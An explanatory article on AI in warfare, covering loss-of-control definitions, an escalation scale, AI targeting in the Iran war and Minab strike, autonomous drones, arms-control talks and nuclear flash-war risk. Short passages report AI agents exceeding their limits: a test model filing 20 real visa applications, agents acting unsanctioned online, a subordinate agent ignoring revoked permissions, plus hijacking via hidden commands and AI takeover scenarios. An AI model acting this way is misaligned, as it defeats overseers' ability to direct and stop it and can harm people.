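# AI in military conflict: the range of outcomes, from limited strikes to global takeover

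## What counts as military conflict involving AI, and how its scale is measured

Military conflict involving artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of armed force, or of computer sabotage for the same ends, in which AI systems pick targets, run operations or take part as a side of their own. Automation in war dates back at least to the Second World War, when some torpedoes homed in on the sound of a ship, and dozens of countries have for years defended their warships with fully autonomous anti-missile guns, as Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) recount in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. Those guns are *autonomous weapons*, meaning that they select and attack a target without a human choosing it. Newer AI models are less specialised, and the same model may write software, sort intelligence reports and look for weak points in a foreign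 network. Researchers now discuss outcomes that run from one drone strike to a world in which a single government, a handful of people or AI systems themselves hold power over every state. Limited strikes involving AI already happen, but a global takeover is hypothetical, and experts disagree about whether it could happen at all.

### Agents, misalignment and loss of control

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an *AI agent* pursues a goal through many steps with little human direction. It uses tools such as a web browser and may hand parts of the job to other agents. Agents are useful to militaries because they can keep working unsupervised, but this also means there may be nobody to catch an error before it causes damage.

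*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system aims at and what its developers or users intend. Developers do not write a model's goals down line by line. They train it on data and reward good answers, and they cannot fully predict what behaviour comes out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence, describes two ways this goes wrong. Sometimes the reward is a poor stand-in for the real goal: in one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators, and no better at being right. Sometimes the model draws the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. (None of this presupposes that software has experiences. An "aim" here is the result that a system's behaviour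 keeps working towards.)

*Loss of control* is a situation in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, either temporarily or permanently. This definition is deliberately loose because people who use the term disagree about its meaning. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compare two official definitions. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Its glossary uses the slightly weaker phrase "no clear path" to regaining control.

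Read literally, the European wording covers some small incidents that fall well outside the International AI Safety Report's definition. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts one that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test could not load a practice copy of a US government form, so it found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them.

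Definitions also differ on how control is lost. The International AI Safety Report focuses on *active* loss, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them. It treats *passive* loss, in which people come to rely on AI for decisions they no longer really make, separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) includes both, and adds that people might deliberately release highly independent agents.

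Definitions of loss of control also differ in whose control they mean. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. A commander needs a more practical definition. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, proposes that accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain an unauthorised action within the time the mission requires. In its example, an operator withdraws a logistics system's permission to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but a subordinate agent keeps redirecting them. This definition is the easiest to test because nobody has to prove that the software meant to disobey, but it doesn't measure how much was lost, whether a convoy or a country.

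Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025 and found loss of control "weakly plausible". The grade reflects the quality of the evidence and does not give a probability, and newer models have already surpassed the ones studied. The Singapore Consensus, from July 2026, still judged current capabilities insufficient for loss of control.

Control and alignment do not always go together. Uuk and colleagues point out that safety measures may hold a misaligned system in check. For military purposes, it matters at least as much that a perfectly obedient system can fight a terrible war if someone orders it to.

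### Three kinds of belligerent

The familiar kind of party to a military conflict involving AI is a state that uses it. The state's army or intelligence service runs the systems, and its government is accountable for what they do.

A small group can also use AI against other states or its own. The group might be a terrorist cell, or it might be a head of government, a few generals or the executives of an AI company. If leaders like these use AI systems in place of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation they would otherwise need, this is called an *AI-enabled coup*.

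Finally, an AI system might act for itself, outside anyone's authority and resisting correction. Writers on the subject call this *rogue AI*.

The boundaries of military conflict are sometimes unclear. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts the large-scale risks of AI by whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one group, and whether they intended the harm. It separates criminal from state weaponisation by whether the AI's creators act for a government body. Coup plotters who hold office and turn the state's own systems against it fit both categories.

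Critch and Russell also describe a conflict that no person or single machine sets out to start. In their story of a "production web", competing firms automate their management until whole industries run without people and trade mainly with each other. Humanity depends on these firms for its basic needs and notices too late that they are using up farmland, water and air. In one ending, people and automated companies come to "military-level conflict". This is closest to AI acting for itself, though the AI would then be a large part of the economy.

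A more immediate question is how to classify attacks by hijacked agents. In October 2026 three US agencies published guidance on "SI control incidents", their term for significant *uninstructed* actions by agents that compromise the limits an operator has set. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which President Trump has ordered the US government to use in place of AI, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*.) National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action does not count as uninstructed if an adversary directed it, for example through commands hidden in material that the agent reads. Applied to war, this rule would sensibly treat the hijacker as the belligerent and the agent as the weapon. But the rule is meant for investigators with access to the logs, and a government under attack might not know for some time whether it faces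 a hijacker or an agent acting without instructions.

### Five levels of conflict

The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Level | What happens | Who could do it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single strike or intrusion | One attack on one target, physical or digital | A state, a small group or an AI system | A drone finds and hits one vehicle; an agent breaks into one company's network |
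| 2. Sustained campaign | Attacks go on for weeks or months with one purpose | A state, a small group or an AI system | Agents repeatedly black out a country's power grid |
| 3. General war between states | States fight with most of what they have, possibly including nuclear weapons | States, though a small group or an AI system could set it off | Two nuclear powers bomb each other after software mistakes an exercise for an attack |
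| 4. Seizure of one state | New rulers take over a government and nobody inside the country can remove them | A small group, an invading state or an AI system | A president dissolves parliament with the help of AI-run police |
| 5. Control over all states | One party can impose its will on every government | A state, a small group or AI systems (an *AI takeover*) | One country disarms all its rivals and dictates terms |

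Conflict need not progress through these levels in order. A system capable of a takeover would gain little from an early strike that put its developers on guard, so level 5 might occur without level 1. In the production web, power has already shifted before anyone considers fighting. A coup could be bloodless if the security forces are machines that obey the plotters, or if people do not resist. Most low-level incidents do not escalate. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in August 2026 that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. According to Eurasia Review, the institute shut the runs down and found no real-world harm.

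The ranking of levels 3 and 4 is open to dispute. A nuclear war would kill far more people than a typical coup, but a coup by definition changes who rules, and a war may not. Extinction has no row. It could follow from level 3, through a nuclear winter and the collapse of farming, or from level 5, if whoever or whatever holds power has no use for people.

The levels also do not distinguish wars by their aims. In a *limited war*, the parties fight for a better settlement. Britain, for example, fought in 1982 to recover the Falkland Islands and did not seek to take Buenos Aires. In a *total war*, at least one party fights to leave the enemy unable to resist, as the Allies did in the Second World War when they demanded Germany's unconditional surrender. Casualties are a bad guide to which aim a party has. The enemy has to survive a limited war, since somebody must agree to the settlement. General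 war between states can be of either kind, and can change from one to the other while it is going on. An attempt at level 5 is total in its aim even if nobody fires a shot, because a state that can still resist is not yet under control.

### Counting deaths and damage

The simplest measure of scale is the number of deaths. Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least one million people, within minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. They chose this figure because it falls between the two in an earlier definition, under which 10,000 deaths might not qualify and 10 million would. In 2023, they judged that autonomous weapons alone were unlikely to cause a catastrophe of this size soon, given what the weapons cost and how many could be built. They were much more worried about AI combined with nuclear weapons. Their assessment of how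 many autonomous weapons could be produced is the part most likely to become outdated.

MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* sorts the harm from individual AI incidents into 13 kinds, and a language model rates each kind on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. Because the taxonomy covers incidents one at a time, it misses harm that builds up slowly over many events.

In November 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research tried to cover the whole range of loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and kept the passages that described, step by step, how an AI system could cause an outcome that met at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. That left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate the damage in dollars.

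Each of the 12 then got a score from 0 to 100 for *severity* (how many people suffer, and how badly) and another for *persistence* (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way). The conversion from dollars is logarithmic:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The scale is logarithmic, running from 0 for one dollar of damage to 100 for 550 trillion dollars, so each tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points. The least damaging scenario, at roughly 30 billion dollars, scores 71.

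Two boundaries divide the scale into three degrees.

- **Deviation** is harm below 1.4 billion dollars, a score of 62, that people can stop easily. The visa applications would belong here.
- **Bounded loss of control** is great damage that people can contain in the end, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is damage of the greatest possible extent that nobody can ever reverse, such as human extinction.

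The Apollo team took the lower boundary from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached a billion dollars, and adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used 100 million dollars for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so the team could equally have set the boundary about 7 points lower. That would not have changed the result, because no scenario scores near the boundary. The team wanted the upper boundary to mark existential catastrophe but found no numerical definition of one in the literature, so it chose 550 trillion dollars as an illustration. It says that none of the boundaries is exact.

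Eight scenarios were bounded: two failures of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, and one each of war, cyber incident, economic disruption and mass manipulation. Four were strict, all of them extinction. None was a deviation, so Stix and colleagues infer that researchers do not mean small mishaps when they talk about loss of control. That seems right as a description of usage, but their sample was unlikely to include any deviations. They had picked works about the implications of future AI progress, and few people write scenarios about an AI agent's minor errors.

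War mostly falls into the middle category. Stix and colleagues class an AI system that escalates a conflict until both sides are bombing each other as bounded, because the devastation would usually stay within some region. Such a conflict is already level 3 on the five-level scale.

A bigger problem with the two axes is that the team, lacking separate data, used the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, and all the points on the chart fall on a single line. A short, ruinous war and a slow decline that nobody can stop would appear at the same point if they cost the same.

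### Who holds power afterwards

Stix and colleagues also excluded human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method. This is understandable, since they had to produce a dollar figure, but it leaves out much of what levels 4 and 5 cover.

Deaths and economic damage do not measure changes in who rules. If a small group used AI-run police to take over a rich country overnight, without killing anyone or disrupting business, the death count would be zero and the economic damage might not reach the threshold for a deviation. A nuclear war between two states could kill tens of millions of people and do far more economic damage, yet leave both governments in power. An AI takeover that kept everybody fed might even show up as economic growth. It would fit Stix and colleagues' verbal description of their upper boundary, the point where humanity loses control over its future "in an absolute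 sense", but a dollar score would not reflect it.

So a third measure is needed besides deaths and persistence: who holds power afterwards, and whether anyone else can still take it from them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and says it is always relative to *who* is in control and at *what level*. After a coup, citizens have lost control over who governs to the plotters, but may keep a good deal of control over their own work and households. Citizens of the country next door may have lost nothing. An AI takeover differs from a coup in that no group of humans holds power at the top afterwards.

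This definition of losing control is too broad to serve as a warning. Those who proposed it say that the potential for losing control in this sense has existed for a long time, and that AI can cause it through disruption alone, without gaining any control. The definition also doesn't provide a numerical measure of scale, but it does distinguish a coup from a nuclear war.

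## Limited strikes: what AI already does in targeting and weapons

Armies already use AI at the lowest level of the scale, an attack on a single target. Soldiers call the steps of such an attack the *kill chain*: find something, identify it, track it, decide whether to attack, attack, and assess the result. AI now does part of the work at several of these steps. How much a human still decides varies between armies, and sometimes between drones in the same army.

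### Software that recommends and weapons that choose

People use "AI weapon" for two different things. Targeting software runs in a headquarters, where it combines intelligence and recommends targets to people, who then order the strike. An autonomous weapon picks its target after launch, so the person who launched it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Many military drones are neither, because a pilot steers them all the way. A weapon can also be autonomous without AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes. In AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde gives the landmine as an example, since it explodes under whoever steps on it.

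News reports about robots in battle often leave unclear whether people or AI controlled them. In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* also cites a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS found that people had steered the ground robots by remote control in a similar operation near Kharkiv in December 2024.

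### The steps of a strike

Finding a target mostly means sorting through more data than people can read or listen to. Ukraine's Zvook system uses listening stations that cost about $500 each to pick up the sound of drones up to 4.8 kilometres away, and it passes on each detection within 12 seconds. CSIS puts Zvook's false alarm rate at 1.6 percent. Another Ukrainian program, Griselda, transcribes and sorts intercepted Russian messages, and its founder claims it replaces 99 percent of the human work. The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders.

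In the next step, software identifies what a camera has seen. CSIS reports that Ukrainian systems could once recognise a target from 300 metres and can now do so from about a kilometre in combat, or two kilometres in good conditions. The models can tell tanks, artillery, vehicles and infantry apart, and their developers want them to spot decoys that fool people.

AI has made the most measurable difference in tracking a target and steering into it. A small drone usually loses its radio link near the target, because of jamming or because the ground blocks the signal. A guidance module lets it finish the flight alone, and the most common one in Ukraine can follow a target moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. According to CSIS, these modules raise the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. That reduces the average number of drones needed for one hit from between five and ten to fewer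 than two, which is consistent with what CSIS heard about how many drones units send. These numbers come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and manufacturers have an incentive to report high hit rates.

Software can steer a drone into a target that a human chose. In a method that the Polish outlet OKO.press described in 2024 and recalls in *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest*, the pilot picks the target or group of targets and the software takes over for the final approach. In March 2025, CSIS reported that it had found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that ran the whole process by itself. Press reports from June and August 2026 describe exceptions.

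After an attack, somebody has to assess what it hit. This is harder when the weapon has no radio link, because it cannot send back pictures. A Ukrainian unit that tested such drones had to send human-piloted ones to look at the damage.

### Targeting software in the Iran war

The US campaign against Iran lasted from February 28, 2026 until a ceasefire on April 8, according to Janes. The campaign as a whole was at least level 2, but it consisted of thousands of separate strikes. US Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, said that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Defense One, 2026). Its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of more than 13,000 by April 6. That averages about 340 a day, around a third of the first day's count. Both counts are the attacker's own figures.

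Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has confirmed that his staff used AI throughout. In a video reported by DefenseScoop, he said that AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or even days, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. In March, the Washington Post reported that Maven was generating and ranking targets, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

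AI seems to have sped up only the last stage of planning for the 1,000 targets. People involved in a later Pentagon investigation said staff once took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check it against the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of this in several minutes. But General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer, said the campaign followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against "this particular target set", according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. The pace also depended on how many bombers, ships and missiles were within reach.

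The United States may also have used autonomous weapons. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations event, published as *AI Drones and the War in Iran*, said that US forces had used some of their new autonomous weapons, and analysts told AFP much the same. Such use is compatible with Cooper's assurance only if the "final decision" can mean the decision to launch.

### The school in Minab

The first day's list of sites included the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Trump administration at first blamed Iranian forces. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. By late September the US government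 had not publicly accepted responsibility.

There is little doubt about who fired, but the cause is less certain. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, and what is known of it comes from anonymous officials. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and many other articles rely on the same Bloomberg report, so they don't independently confirm it. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the most detailed version of the officials' account.

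The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite pictures show that walls separated the two by 2017, and one from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and painted walls. An intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

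Several people might still have caught the error after that, but the White House wanted an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site. That review was customary but not required, and reviewers might not have raised any questions.

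Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and that the company is not responsible for the data fed into it. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with this work said the function had already caught some anomalies. If so, the check that staff had wrongly counted on in February was feasible.

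None of the reporting establishes that AI decided to attack a school. The mistake began with an old database entry, which could have misled a planning staff working without AI. In 2021, before Maven became central to US operations, US forces misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike. AI more plausibly contributed by reducing the time people spent on each target. A staff that works on a target list for hours has more chances to open a recent image and see a soccer pitch, though nobody can prove that it would have.

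United Nations investigators blamed people for the strike. They found reasonable grounds to conclude that it was a war crime, and said that the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the investigators report, as having achieved nothing.

### Drones that choose their own targets

The first reported killings by fully autonomous drones became public in June 2026. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) quoted Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone company, on a test in 2024. A Ukrainian unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar launched ten small quadcopters towards the front. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for targets and attacked them. The drones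 had no link to their operators and sent back no video.

The evidence for the deaths is weak. According to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, piloted drones sent afterwards found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck, and the unit inferred that the autonomous drones had hit them. No footage shows an attack. OKO.press adds that Kokhanovskyy was not present and that the Ukrainian ministries did not answer questions about the test. He supplied the technology, so he had some interest in its success. The test probably happened, but the cause of the soldiers' deaths is only inferred. Some later commentary gives only the date of the report, which makes the test look like a 2026 event.

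People at the same press event said the Ukrainian government bans AI from the final stage of an attack. That is hard to reconcile with the mass production of guidance modules, unless the ban covers only choosing the target. Even that limit may be weakening. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that his country had lately tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

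There is much better evidence about a Russian drone that exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* both summarise the New York Times investigation. Operators had sent the drone towards the gas station, and its onboard software was supposed to choose the exact point of attack. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and blew up near people sheltering below.

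Investigators recovered a small, unencrypted Nvidia computer from the wreckage, so they could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code listing the kinds of object it should attack, including propane tanks. Air defence officials said that none of the half-dozen drones in the group emitted radio signals. The Ukrainian side supplied most of this evidence, but Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was one of its products. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with autonomous targeting.

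Whether a human chose the target depends on what counts as the target. Humans chose the gas station for the Russian drone, and its software was meant to choose a tank there. In the Ukrainian test, humans chose only a stretch of the front, and anything the drones recognised in that area was a target. The Ukrainian drones were therefore more autonomous than the Russian one, although the evidence for what they did is weaker.

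### How strikes of this kind go wrong

Human approval of each strike is a safeguard only if the person has time to think. According to OKO.press, Israeli officers in Gaza often had seconds to accept or reject the targets proposed by programs such as Lavender. De Roucy-Rochegonde asks what kind of supervision would keep an operator from becoming a "rubber stamp". Central Command's promise that humans make the final decision does not settle that question, because a human can still approve a wrong target, as happened in Minab. Such haste leads to deaths at level 1, and it could widen a war between nuclear powers.

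Autonomous weapons don't rely on a hurried human, but they have a different weakness. Their software learns from examples, and nobody can test it on every street and in every kind of weather. The drone in Zaporizhzhia killed the people below when it flew into a building; it had not mistaken them for propane tanks. The city's defenders now try to cause such failures on purpose, preferably in empty places. They have propped up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

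Weapons that keep learning after deployment would be even harder to predict. In Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, points out that a certificate describes a system as it was when it was tested. If the system then adapts to battlefield data, some of which the enemy may have faked, the certificate loses its value. It also becomes unclear whether the commander, the developer or the office that approved the weapon should answer for a mistake. Areej says this is a warning about the future, since neither the Ukrainian nor the Russian drones adapted in this way.

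Sometimes people lose control of a machine. On June 23, 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of a California harbour for a US Navy test when the vessel's engine started. The vessel shot forward, capsized the boat and threw the captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention. The Navy blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not tell DefenseScoop whether it came from a person or a technical fault (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

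Weeks later, in another test, one drone boat stalled and a second ran into it and vaulted over its deck. That August, a person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies. Nothing suggests that either boat was pursuing a goal of its own. Still, the tow accident meets Eurasia Review's practical test of lost control, because nobody stopped the engine in the seconds available.

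### What a single strike requires

The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone belongs to a line that Nvidia sells to students and hobbyists, with prices starting at $249. To attack by itself, a drone needs a camera, software that recognises a few kinds of object, a way to navigate without radio, and the ability to steer into what it has recognised. It also needs explosives and somebody to launch it. It does not need to plan or use language, or to know that there is a war on. General intelligence, meaning the ability to handle most tasks that a person can, is not on the list. (An intrusion into a computer network is also level 1, but AI agents that carry one out rely on much more general models.)

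Cheap components also weaken part of a 2023 argument by Maas and colleagues, who judged that autonomous weapons were unlikely to kill a million people soon, partly because of their cost. One Ukrainian company now sells a guidance module for $50 to $100. Ukraine built about two million drones in 2024, but its armed forces bought only 10,000 with AI that year. At such prices, the electronics no longer limit the number of AI drones, though explosives and launch crews still do. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could acquire weapons like these.

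More intelligence would help AI weapons strike the right target. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Recognising a propane tank is much easier than working out that a former barracks is now a school, or judging whether destroying a target justifies killing the people beside it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2026 that even the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Russia's use of a far simpler system suggests that armies may not wait for AI to become that reliable.

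### Rules on human control

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though the ordinary laws of war apply to them. Most national policies call for human control without specifying how much. The United States calls for "appropriate levels of human judgement", which does not require a person to approve each target. In its 2022 policy on military AI, Britain's Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" and accepted that this could mean live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. A government could argue under this wording that sending a drone to one chosen site is enough human involvement. France bans fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's control.

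Talks in Geneva in November 2026 made little progress toward firmer rules on autonomous weapons. They were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed that negotiations begin. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should be binding.

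Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal. The UN General Assembly does not need consensus. In October, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Supporters could also write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997. The United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and both are now building autonomous weapons.

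Even a strong treaty might leave out the software that armies use most. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the agenda was "very narrow", because it did not cover the use of AI to generate targets. A ban on those terms would not apply to Maven, though it could apply to the drone in Zaporizhzhia, depending on how the ban defined a target.

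## How a limited war between states could grow into nuclear war

A limited war between two nuclear powers stays limited only while both governments know roughly what is happening and can stop when they choose. AI could undermine both conditions even if no one gives it control of a nuclear weapon. Maas and colleagues warn that AI systems "in, around, or against" nuclear weapons could all make escalation more likely. For now, the systems around the weapons deserve the most attention: drones fighting nearby, software that detects attacks, and language models that help staff prepare options for leaders.

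### Fighting that is too fast to stop

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, calls the extreme case a *flash war*. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he compared it to a stock market flash crash, where trading programs react to each other within milliseconds and prices collapse before people can step in.

In a war, unintended escalation might start when one side's drones come too close and the other side's defences fire automatically. The drones' software treats this as an attack and fires back, which sets off more defences. Each program follows a rule that its owners consider defensive, but nobody has tested the two sets of rules together, because enemies don't share their software. By the time the leaders hear about it, the battle is much bigger than either side ordered, and there is no agreed account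 of who started it. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too violently, but Scharre sees no good equivalent in war, where nobody can call a timeout.

This already exists on a small scale in warships' anti-missile defences, which have an automatic mode for attacks too fast for the crew to handle. Navies have rarely used such modes in combat, but Patriot air defence batteries were involved in a couple of friendly-fire incidents in 2003. Scharre imagines this zone of machine combat growing until it covers a whole front. Chen Hanghui, of the Chinese army's Army Command College, has described a similar "singularity", at which people can no longer keep up and must hand most decisions to machines.

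In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre expects the move toward war beyond human control to take decades, and he calls such a war unlikely even in the medium term. He expects the fastest change in cyberwarfare, where operations aren't delayed by moving fuel or ships. That seems right, so the first flash war might be an exchange of network attacks with few visible casualties.

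A flash war can become nuclear without a human decision only if automated systems have been given the ability to launch nuclear weapons. Otherwise, people still decide whether to use them, and that decision depends heavily on what they believe at the time.

### Warnings that nobody can test

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built an intelligence system called VRYAN to estimate how likely a surprise American attack was. It collected possible signs of preparation, such as the stocks in US blood banks and the whereabouts of senior leaders. According to Scharre, KGB agents earned credit for sending in reports, and much of the data was bogus.

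A modern system could read far more material and still have the same weakness. Developers can check an image classifier's answer by looking at the actual object, but there are no past surprise nuclear attacks against which to check software that puts the probability of one at 70 percent. Any reasons the software gives may not reflect how it arrived at the number. An enemy, or a third party that wants the two sides to fight, could also feed it false evidence.

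Because nuclear attacks are so rare, most alarms can be false even when a warning system is accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million and that the system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Even if the system never misses a real attack, an alarm is about 100 times more likely to be false than true. During a war, a real attack is more likely, so an alarm is more likely to be true, but nobody knows by how much.

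Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983, faced a similar problem when his screen showed five American missiles. He correctly decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. Scharre doubts that an AI system trained on limited data would have made the same judgement.

### Orders given in advance and missiles that might not survive

If the enemy is fast, there is a case for making decisions beforehand, as a captain does by switching on a ship's automatic mode. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, has asked how the United States would respond if its competitors let machines make decisions that were worse but faster.

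Scharre describes an "always/never" dilemma, in which nuclear weapons should always work when the leader gives the order and never otherwise. If a leader authorises junior commanders or software to fire once the capital is destroyed, the weapons are more likely to work in that case, but also more likely to go off by mistake. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats can be more credible when an automated system backs them, because humans have less control. A government that believed this would have a reason to automate and to say so publicly.

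A state may also feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons early if it fears that an enemy could find and destroy them. Many states rely on mobile missiles and submarines that an attacker cannot find, so that some will survive to strike back. AI could help an enemy track them by sorting through satellite pictures and sensor data. Scharre thinks this may prove technically difficult, but he says the fear of it already drives countries such as China to build more nuclear weapons. This fear can do damage even if nobody is planning a disarming strike, because a general who expects to lose his missiles within the hour has little time to find out whether a warning is false.

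### One crisis, hour by hour

Arden and Brova are invented states with nuclear weapons. They have fought for ten days over a group of islands, and neither wants to conquer the other. Arden has the larger arsenal. Brova has a few dozen nuclear missiles, which it moves around on trucks.

| Hour | What happens | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | In a storm, Arden's drone boats drift towards a Brovan frigate. Its automatic defences sink two of them. The other boats and Arden's coastal missiles fire back. Within 15 minutes the two sides lose four ships and 300 sailors. | The frigate's captain, by leaving the automatic mode off. Once the firing starts, probably nobody. |
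| 1:00 | Each leader hears that the other side attacked first. | Either leader, by telephoning the other and pulling back from the islands. |
| 3:00 | Arden's warning software reports a 70 percent chance of a nuclear attack within a day. Brova's leader has entered a bunker, its hospitals are asking for blood, and its missile trucks have left their garages. | An analyst, by noticing that a bloody sea battle would explain all three signs. |
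| 4:00 | Arden sends drones to follow the trucks. Brova's generals conclude that Arden is about to destroy them. | Arden's leader, by keeping the drones away and telling Brova so. |
| 6:00 | Brova's leader allows missile crews to fire if they come under attack and cannot reach the capital. | Brova's leader, by refusing, or by requiring a second headquarters to agree. |
| 8:00 | Arden bombs a radar station that also relays messages to one of the missile crews. The crew loses contact with the capital and hears explosions. | Arden's planners, by finding out what else the station does. The crew's commander, by waiting. |
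| 8:20 | The commander fires one nuclear missile at an Arden air base. | Nobody, once the missile is in the air. |
| 8:50 | Arden's leader must decide whether this is a mistake or the start of a larger attack. | Arden's leader, by waiting to see whether a second missile follows. |

The best chances to stop the escalation come early, when a telephone call might still work. Later, people who know less and have less time make the decisions. Machines did the fighting in the first 15 minutes and produced the 70 percent figure, but people made the other choices, most of which would have looked sensible to them at the time. The scenario requires many things to go wrong in a row, and real governments usually have strong reasons to keep a limited war limited. It shows how the mechanisms could connect, but gives no evidence of how often they would.

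### Language models in simulated crises

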